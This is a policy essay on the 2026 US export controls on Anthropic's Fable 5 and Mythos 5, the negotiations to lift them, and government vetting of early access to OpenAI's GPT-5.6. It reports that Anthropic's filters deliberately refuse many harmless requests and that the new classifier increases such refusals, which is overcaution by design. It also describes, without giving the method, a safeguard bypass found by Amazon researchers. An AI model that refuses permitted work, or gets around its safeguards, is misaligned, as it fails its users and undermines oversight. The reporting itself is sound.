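Security officials distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace part of the distrust to the Glasswing membership list. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration approved them. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China.

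The White House told reporters that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over this firm. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company withdrew the firm's access without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before the June 9 release, which would mean officials were considering controls before anyone brought them the problem.

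Within days of the release, Amazon researchers reported a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon passed the finding to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources, who know Amazon's side of the story, said Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's advanced models.

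Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to look into the problem. The agency replied that users could get around the safeguards, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

### Two accounts of June 12

The best document from that Friday is Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), posted that evening. On the government's side, David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the administration, gave his version on X under his own name. Almost everything else comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

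| Point | Anthropic and people close to it | Administration officials and people close to them |
|---|---|---|
| The release | The company gave notice several times, and the government did not object | Anthropic knew that users might get past the safeguards and released the model anyway |
| Warning on June 12 | A call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down | Officials spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model |
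| Evidence | Officials described the problem only orally, and their letter gave no details | A trusted partner of both sides had found the problem |
| Amodei's response | He argued on the phone that the problem was minor, and the company did not refuse to resolve it | He refused to fix or withdraw the model |

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the government had not objected to the release date. Freifeld, who covered the dispute for Reuters, reported a stronger claim from a person close to the company, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment. The difference matters because an official who only doesn't object has taken no responsibility for the release. Neither report cites a written approval.

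Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then acted reluctantly. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites Politico's report that Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. Other officials, speaking anonymously, described Amodei as aloof and unavailable when the White House called. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic disputed this. The officials' description also fits badly with Sacks's account, in which Amodei received the administration's request and refused it.

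Both sides agree that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market, that Amodei told them the finding was minor, and that the model stayed up until the order came. Anthropic already knew about the finding from Amazon, and learned on Friday how seriously the government took it. The two sides still disagree on whether Amodei also refused to repair the safeguards. If officials did allow only 90 minutes, his only choice was whether to take the model down, because the eventual repair required Anthropic to train and test a new filter.

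### The order to Amodei

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the June 12 letter to Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) and Freifeld's report for Reuters. Both news organizations saw copies. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. From then on, the company needed a license to let any "foreign person", anywhere, use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

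Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered foreign customers in the United States and abroad, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

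The letter was an unusual kind of order called an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a license for something, and doesn't have to publish a rule that applies to anyone else. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the letter an unprecedented extension of export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

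Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal basis for the controls was weak in at least two ways. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner. He also warned that such users might obtain the models, but did not explain what they would do with them.

The other weakness is that a deemed export requires someone to release technology to a foreigner, and using Fable 5 may not count as a "release". Users send the model questions and get answers, but they never see its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and held that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release. The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model by training another model on its answers,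 a danger Anthropic has often warned about. The *Review* essay finds the government's position novel and uncertain rather than hopeless.

Anthropic obeyed the order but publicly objected to it. In a statement, the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and technically grounded. It wrote that a general standard of withdrawing products over one narrow finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

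There was no published standard Anthropic could meet to get its models back. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). In practice, Anthropic had to find out what would satisfy Lutnick, so it needed somebody he was willing to talk to.

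### How Brown and Heck came to lead

Amodei spoke for Anthropic on Friday. Politico counted three calls between him and various officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026), and Lutnick spoke to him while the department was drafting its letter. A person with knowledge of the events told WIRED that Lutnick held several calls over the weekend with Brown and Sarah Heck, the head of public policy. By Monday, WIRED described Brown and Heck as leading the discussions for Anthropic.

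This puts the change of lead negotiator at June 13 or 14, within about two days of the order. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that Amodei also spent that weekend on the phone, trying unsuccessfully to get the decision reversed, so the administration was briefly hearing from both founders.

Brown was a surprising choice because his job as chief compute officer is to obtain and run the chips and data centers on which Anthropic trains and serves its models, which involves neither export licensing nor software security. No public statement explains who chose him or why, but there are some plausible reasons. As a co-founder, he could speak for the company in a way that a head of policy could not. He had also stayed out of the dispute over military use of Claude, in which officials had attacked Amodei by name. As recently as April, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called Amodei "an ideological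 lunatic" at a congressional hearing. Brown's regular work also involved data centers, which the administration wanted more of.

Heck had attended the February meeting with Hegseth alongside Amodei, so she knew how the previous negotiation had gone wrong. Brown was the more senior of the two, and later accounts mostly credit him.

Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that Amodei took a "hands-off role" in the talks with Commerce, according to people familiar with them. A chief executive can stay off the calls and still approve every offer, and nothing in their reporting suggests that Amodei gave up the final decision.

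### The technical staff and the June 15 talks

Anthropic's security researchers met officials online every day from Friday, and senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team, and Nicholas Carlini, a senior security researcher, flew in for Monday's talks. Officials told Axios they also expected Dave Orr, another senior member of the technical staff.

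These people could discuss how serious the bypass was, which Brown and Heck could not settle on their own. A narrow bypass gets a model to give one kind of answer it should have refused. A universal one gives access to a whole class of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic said no tester had found one for Fable 5. The company sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, so some bypasses reach only harmless material. Anthropic placed Amazon's finding in that group, but the NSA's answer had given officials a more alarming impression.

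Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get past, which many security experts doubt any developer can build. A negotiator without technical help might have promised them anyway, or refused to discuss fixes at all. With Graham and Carlini present, Anthropic could offer to block the reported technique without guaranteeing that no one would find another.

The talks took place at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. Researchers from CAISI, the department's AI testing center, attended with staff of National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who was not there himself. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. Anthropic repeated that the concerns were overblown. Officials kept the controls in place but said they were willing to find a way to bring Fable 5 back if Anthropic fully resolved the problem, according to people briefed on the matter. By Tuesday the two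 sides had reached an impasse.

### From impasse to withdrawal

The first signs of progress came on June 18, when Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore both models and on a joint method for judging how dangerous a future bypass is. The same day, an Anthropic manager in Seoul told reporters he was "very confident" that the models would return soon. In an interview Axios (2026) published on June 19, President Trump was asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security. He answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe".

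On Friday, June 26, Lutnick reopened Mythos 5 to a limited group. His letter, which Bloomberg News saw, went to a new addressee. Wingrove and Metz write that he sent it to the company's chief compute officer, which is Brown's post. Lutnick dropped the license requirement for organizations on an attached list, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign staff, and he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him. He called the organizations "trusted partners", and there were more than a hundred, all US companies or federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

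Fable 5 stayed offline over that weekend while the talks continued. On Tuesday, June 30, Lutnick announced on X that he was withdrawing the June 12 controls on both models, after his department evaluated the remaining risk that the models might reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Public access to Fable 5 resumed on July 1. Lutnick again sent a letter, though it is less certain that he addressed this one to Brown.

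The fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and stops the main model from answering certain requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique Amazon described in over 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of the government's opinion, but Anthropic published it while the government was still watching closely, so a false account would have been risky.

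### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's promises appear in Lutnick's letters and in the company's own announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5*, which contains the longest-term commitments. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", meaning Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but did not elaborate. The German broadcaster DW, citing the June 30 letter as seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks on its own initiative and to cooperate with the government. The last column of the table below is an inference from the nature of the work.

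| Commitment | What it covers | Who at Anthropic would have to deliver it |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for chosen government partners, who can test a model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic staff to help them | Future models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security | Research and product teams, Frontier Red Team |
| Quick reports to the government on significant bypasses and misuse, with new safeguards shared for testing | Significant cases, without limit to particular models | Safeguards and security teams |
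| Threat reports for the government before publication | Anthropic's findings on how people misuse its models | Threat intelligence staff |
| Dedicated teams and a "significant compute allocation" for joint research | Shared government priorities in AI security | Research teams and Brown's compute department |
| Work toward a voluntary security standard | All developers of the most advanced models | Policy and safety teams |

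Anthropic conceded less than the length of this list suggests. It had already been letting US government partners test models before release for nearly two years, and it described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. The commitments don't give an agency a fixed testing period or the power to stop a release. The phrase "materially advance the capability frontier" is open to interpretation, and Anthropic did not specify who would decide which models qualify.

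But Lutnick did not need a contract to enforce these voluntary promises. He had shown that he could take a model off the market in an afternoon, and in the June 26 letter he reserved the right to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the outcome *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). After those 18 days, Anthropic had reason to keep its promises even though they were voluntary.

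### Who had the authority to promise it

Of these commitments, only setting aside computing capacity for government research falls clearly within Brown's job as chief compute officer. A large allocation would leave less for customers and for Anthropic's own scientists. Promising early access affects when a model can go on sale and who sees it unfinished, so Brown would ordinarily need agreement from the people who run research and product. Brown would also need agreement from the staff who write threat reports.

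Amodei outranked all of these people and is the most likely person to have approved the package. Anthropic announced the commitments together, as company policy on future models, so it is less likely that several department heads each approved their own parts. Amodei wasn't on the calls, but Brown could take terms back to him between meetings.

It is not publicly known whether the board approved the commitments. Directors had reason to take an interest, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only weeks earlier and had just lost its two newest products for more than two weeks. Bove points out that the risk of another shutdown would be a concern in the share sale.

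Anthropic published the commitments without naming an executive accountable for any of them. Suppose an agency complains next year that it received a new model two days before release, too late to test it properly. Brown might remember what he told Lutnick, but other people would be in charge of the schedule, and the agency could not tell from the announcement which of them had to explain the delay.

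### Did the change of negotiator matter?

Brown's arrival did not settle the dispute by itself, and something else changed between June 16 and June 26. He had been talking to Lutnick all weekend when Monday's meeting failed, and at that meeting Anthropic still held the position Amodei had taken on Friday.

The new classifier is the most likely reason the restrictions were lifted. Sacks had written over the first weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that it was up to Anthropic to act. According to Wingrove and Metz's sources, officials told the company that the restrictions would be lifted once it had dealt with their security concerns. Anthropic then built what officials had asked for, the government tested it, and Fable 5 became available again.

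Yet if Anthropic's own tests are right, the classifier removed very little danger. The company found that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to find. The classifier may have mattered more as proof that Anthropic had listened, since sources close to the administration had complained that it didn't. One told Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough to make everybody feel "safe, secure and happy" rather than dismissed. Amodei would have had difficulty conveying that change in attitude after spending a day telling officials that the problem was minor. Brown could present the classifier as cooperation, so the classifier and the change of negotiator each probably made the other more effective.

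The repair explains less about the return of Mythos 5, which came back first despite having fewer safeguards. Lutnick controlled the risk from Mythos 5 through the list of recipients. The dispute before Fable 5 had been about organizations that Anthropic added to its own list, and now additions needed the government's agreement. This concession about who gets the model probably mattered more than the repair for Mythos 5's return.

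Amodei's encounter with Trump seems to have mattered little. Both attended a G7 roundtable in Évian-les-Bains on June 17 with more than two dozen other government and business leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI sat next to Trump, while Amodei sat across the room beside President Emmanuel Macron of France and urged the leaders not to splinter in how they regulate AI. Herrera and Nolan describe no conversation between Amodei and Trump about the controls. The summit may have improved the mood, since Trump's milder remarks appeared two days later, but the working talks could equally explain the reports of a deal.

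More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on June 14 asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They argued that the order had taken the best models away from people who defend computer systems. The next day's talks still failed, and the damage from the controls kept growing. European politicians used the shutdown to argue that their countries should not depend on American AI. The policy was also hurting OpenAI, though Trump's officials had no dispute with the company. OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request and said that such reviews were not sustainable.

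The *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, is dated June 18, the day Politico reported progress toward a deal, so it can hardly have prompted that progress. The letter said that a significant new use of export controls raised important questions for American competitiveness and for other AI developers. Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls before any judge ruled, but the prospect of defending such a weak legal theory gave the department another reason to settle.

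All of these pressures would have existed whoever spoke for Anthropic, so the case that Brown made a difference is modest. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei's distance reduced friction, and Axios later called Brown instrumental in repairing the relationship. These judgments may be correct, but both sides had reason to offer them, since officials could say that the company had become more reasonable and Anthropic could say that it had found the right person to make its case.

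The two founders' results are also hard to compare. Amodei had one afternoon and nothing ready to offer, and officials had described their accusation only orally. Brown had two weeks, and he could offer a tested fix and a list of commitments to a government that was beginning to regret the dispute. He probably made the settlement faster and more pleasant, but Anthropic would probably have reached one without him.

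### Brown and Amodei after the summer

Brown continued to handle the relationship after the emergency ended. On September 2, at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, Lutnick introduced him as "one of the founders of Anthropic" and invited him to tell the company's story. The previous day, Axios' Mike Allen had asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick replied, according to Axios' *Lutnick*. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." He spoke about the company first, then ended by answering yes.

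Brown used the occasion to praise a post by Trump in favor of data centers, and he mentioned Anthropic's support for the administration's pledge on electricity costs. This was his own field and a far easier subject than safeguards. But the same executive was now handling both model access and the goodwill Anthropic needs for its data centers. He might be tempted to make concessions on one to help the other, and colleagues who know only one of the two subjects would have trouble noticing.

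Tino Cuéllar had been in charge of Anthropic's global affairs for a month by then, but it was Brown who shared the stage with Lutnick. *美상무장관·국방부CTO, 앤트로픽 임원과 AI 안전문제 논의* (정, 2026), a mid-September article in South Korea's Herald Economy, reported that Lutnick and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had discussed AI safety with an Anthropic executive. It featured Brown, whose title was still chief compute officer. Michael had called Amodei a liar in February. Brown's contacts now seemed to extend to the Pentagon, with which Anthropic was still in court.

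Amodei returned to dealing with the government at the highest level on Sunday, September 27, when he had a private dinner with Trump (CBS News, *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Two days earlier, a federal appeals court had ruled for the Pentagon in the supply-chain case. *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026) dates the dinner to Sunday. *AI Leaders Powwow With Trump at White House Lunch* (Barmann, 2026) places it on Monday, but Sunday is more likely because Constantin's article was already out on Monday. Amodei had been calling for AI safeguards that Trump rejected, and hours before the dinner Trump summed up his own attitude to AI as "Let's go and let's win". On Tuesday, Amodei was back at the White House for a lunch with other AI chief executives.

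Neither side announced any terms after the dinner. For Anthropic's division of labor, the dinner mainly shows that Amodei had stepped back from only one negotiation. By September, Brown was dealing with cabinet members and Amodei with the president, which lets Amodei settle matters that Brown cannot.

Brown's position has since become more openly political. On October 19, Alex Shultz, who writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry, called him Amodei's "White House whisperer" in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026). A week later, Shultz's *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026) reported that Brown had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a political committee that supports Republican candidates, and $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. None of Brown's few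 earlier donations had gone to Republicans.

Shultz sees the donations as part of Anthropic's effort to please the administration. The timing is consistent with that, but Brown may have donated because of his own political views, and the Wall Street Journal has described him as a Republican. In either case, Brown gave the money personally, so his donations pose the same difficulty for officials as those of OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

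## Government approval of early access to new models

In June 2026, while Tom Brown was negotiating the return of Anthropic's models, the White House asked OpenAI to let officials approve the first customers for an unreleased model. Two months earlier, both companies ran their own programs to decide which organizations could use their most powerful hacking models first. The government's role in these decisions has since grown, mostly through unpublished requests and documents.

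### Glasswing and Daybreak

A model that can find flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders. AI companies therefore give some organizations early access, so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. Someone has to decide which organizations get early access.

Anthropic chose who got early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. OpenAI had a similar consortium, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July 17. In April, OpenAI was also offering a less restricted model to defenders who joined its Trusted Access program. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) describes a briefing that month where Chris Lehane said the approach would let more organizations, such as local water utilities, use advanced tools.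 Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company hoped to work with government departments on the most important uses. OpenAI was about to start vetting and signing up members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By the end of June, the US government was vetting OpenAI's customers instead of the company doing so.

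The administration had approved Anthropic's original list of early users for Glasswing, and the trouble started when the company added names. Officials expected a say over the names before any order gave them one, so CNBC's statement that companies chose their early users until July is too simple for Glasswing. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic was hoping to admit still more businesses when it had to shut the models down.

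A good argument for the company and the government deciding together who gets early access is that each may know things the other doesn't. The company knows what its model can do and who its customers are, but an intelligence agency may know that one of those customers has ties to a hostile government. Sharing the decision gets difficult when the two disagree about whether to give a particular customer access.

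### The June executive order

In early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before they went on sale. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the order took months of infighting and that the final version was scaled back from a draft with a much longer review period.

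On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, the director of the NSA first uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government "collaborate" to select those partners, who use the model before the public does.

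Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so an ordinary customer could wait much longer than a month. Press accounts often describe the 30 days instead as a period before general release.

The order makes the NSA director responsible for designating models but doesn't make anyone responsible for the list of partners. If OpenAI wants to include a customer and an official objects, the word "collaborate" doesn't settle whose choice prevails. The order also sets no criteria for partners and no deadline for the government's answer, and it doesn't require anyone to tell applicants anything. Applicants cannot sue under it either, because Trump specified that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

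Officials have since cited the order as proof that the government does not license AI models, but the relevant passage provides only that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance. Another passage leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

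### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the first group to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

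Two White House offices, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the model's release while the administration built its testing framework. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source for this, called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. On June 24, Altman also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Officials were improvising because the NSA's process for designating models was not due until August.

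Altman told his staff about the request that same Wednesday, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). He added that OpenAI had told officials this was not its preferred long-term arrangement.

OpenAI's public announcement on Friday, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), was vaguer. It described a preview, at the government's request, for "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". The company wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It said it was cooperating because it thought doing so was the fastest way to a broad release.

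OpenAI executives gave reporters a third version that day. They said the company had sent the government a list and received feedback on it, but they could not share how the White House was approving customers. WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports these comments without naming the executives. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that OpenAI also called its situation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

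The accounts differ on whether the government approved customers, commented on them, or was informed of them by OpenAI. Altman's memo is probably the most candid account, because he was writing to employees who would have to turn customers away. A public statement about government approval would have embarrassed the White House, which had just promised not to require it.

OpenAI also gave its own reason for starting small, writing that it chose a phased release partly because tests cannot capture every possible use. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful of the three versions, had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself. Altman gave a simpler explanation in a post on X, quoted by the Center for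 American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats. The post began "Bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. Customers outside the first 20 could not tell whether OpenAI's caution or the government's was keeping them out.

Altman is the only OpenAI executive whom the reports link by name to the request. He met the officials, spoke to Lutnick, told the staff and announced the restriction, so he was both the lead negotiator and the person with the authority to accept. OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested the model. Lehane and Baker had presented the company's own access program in April and would have been natural choices to handle the customer list, but no report mentions them doing so.

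The restriction lasted 13 days. On July 7 a source told Axios that, after more testing and meetings, the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) covered the broad release on July 9.

### One customer's path to GPT-5.6

Ferrin Controls, an imaginary company in Ohio, makes software that opens and closes valves for water utilities. It wants to use Sol to find flaws in its code. On June 26 it reads that about 20 companies have access and that OpenAI hopes to add more the following week, including some international partners. Ferrin could ask OpenAI directly or try Amazon. Amazon's Bedrock service, which rents out AI models, was one route into the preview, according to Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg.

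| Step | Who decides at OpenAI | Who decides in government | What is undocumented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrin asks for access | Probably sales staff, or Amazon's staff if Ferrin uses Bedrock | Nobody | Whether customers could apply at all, or had to wait for an invitation |
| OpenAI puts Ferrin on its list | Someone OpenAI has not named | Nobody, as far as is known | The selection criteria and who signs off on the list |
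| OpenAI sends the list | Someone OpenAI has not named | The White House, though the receiving office is unknown | Whether other agencies also see the list |
| Officials respond | Nobody | One or more unnamed officials | The criteria, the time limit, and whether silence means no |
| OpenAI opens Ferrin's account | OpenAI | Nobody, if the officials' response was only advice | Whether OpenAI ever admitted a customer over an objection |
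| Ferrin uses the model | OpenAI, which monitors accounts for misuse | Unknown | Whether officials can have a customer removed later |
| OpenAI releases the model to everyone | OpenAI, which announces the date | CAISI tests the model, and officials reportedly give a "green light" | Who gave it |

The officials' response is the step that matters most to Ferrin, and almost nothing about it is public. If Ferrin hears nothing for a week, OpenAI may have left it off the list, an official may have objected, or the list may still be unread.

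None of the reports on the preview names a company that the government turned down. Officials may have accepted every customer OpenAI proposed, but they would still have influenced the list, because a company in a hurry to launch will propose customers it expects them to approve.

Ferrin's wait for GPT-5.6 would have ended on July 9 in any case. Under the executive order, the government can take 30 days before the trusted partners start, and a competitor among those partners could then use the new model while Ferrin waits.

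### What the White House denied

Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the "green light" along with a White House official's statement disputing it. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official described any testing or meetings with government experts as voluntary.

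About a week later, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. One person said the government would have to explicitly approve each participant in future releases to partners. A source also said that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week, would put the White House in charge of choosing the participants. Trump's June order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Choosing the customers for new models would considerably expand that role. A White House official again replied that the government does not approve private releases.

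The Next Web sided with CNBC's sources in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, but the article relies on the same CNBC report, so it is not independent evidence.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. CNBC's sources were talking about who gets a model early, while the official was mainly denying that companies need permission to release one. The government could approve every early user without requiring permission for the release itself. But the official also said that the companies decide the scope of a release, which would normally include the list of customers, and this is hard to reconcile with Altman's memo. The memo is better evidence than either account, since a named chief executive was telling his own staff about an arrangement then in force. However, it covers only GPT-5.6, and the wider claim about all future models still depends on unnamed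 sources.

No law required OpenAI to agree to the request. However, the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's best models off the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI certainly took note. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, similarly argues that the supposedly voluntary order had really created an involuntary system of preapproval.

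David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, objected for a different reason. On July 17 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote, arguing that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

### The unpublished framework

Meanwhile, the administration was negotiating the voluntary standards that the June order called for. In early July the Financial Times reported that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who gets access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to Stan. An announcement seemed possible within a week.

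The framework took another month. On August 4, White House staff went through the finished version with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it and that the administration did not plan to publish it.

The framework's known contents come from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but neither phrase has a clear meaning. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to the model and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Various officials, rather than a single office,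 will carry out the review, so a company with a complaint may not know where to take it.

The list of trusted partners was just as unclear. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that companies outside the process, and even US allies, would have to guess how it worked. Outsiders could not tell whether a foreign government might qualify. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Ferrin would have no published rules to consult before trying to join.

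Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the NSA's threshold could reveal what the agency can test, and publishing the partners' names would help thieves find an unreleased model. But the government could name the office that decides, and explain how to ask it to reconsider, without revealing the threshold or the partners.

### From the September pledge to December

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished in September. At the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures concern how a company runs itself more than who may use its models early. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*,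 a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a step toward self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* lists Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI among the executives at the White House meeting. It does not list Altman, who had handled the GPT-5.6 request.

In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Three days later, the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work with a 120-day deadline. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility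 will not be tolerated".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei in the winter, is a member of the task force. In an October interview, he vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. His threat is stronger evidence against the claim that the program is voluntary than what CNBC's sources said, because he is a senior official and made it openly. Companies also can't rely on the rules on trusted partners to limit what "cooperate" means, since even the companies that have seen the rules were given undefined terms. Without such a limit, a cautious company would probably drop any customer an official disliked.

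As of early December 2026, the framework, the list of partners and the criteria for joining it were apparently still private. Trump's June order remains the main public text on how companies and government choose early users, and it addresses that choice only with the word "collaborate". If the task force's 120 days began in mid-October, they end in mid-February 2027.

### Who answers for a refusal

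Suppose a company called Ferrin applies for access to OpenAI's next model and doesn't get it. Its account manager at OpenAI says the government hasn't cleared Ferrin. Ferrin's lawyer then calls the Office of the National Cyber Director, where an official says OpenAI decides who its customers are. Each answer matches what that side has said in public, and Ferrin has no one left to appeal to because neither side accepts responsibility for the decision.

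A lawsuit would be difficult. American courts can generally review an agency's final decision, but the government could argue that its comments on OpenAI's list were not a decision. OpenAI, as a private company, is mostly free to choose its customers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the system a "backdoor licensing regime". Roytburg and Nolan report critics' warnings that, without criteria or appeals, the government could discriminate among companies that have no legal recourse.

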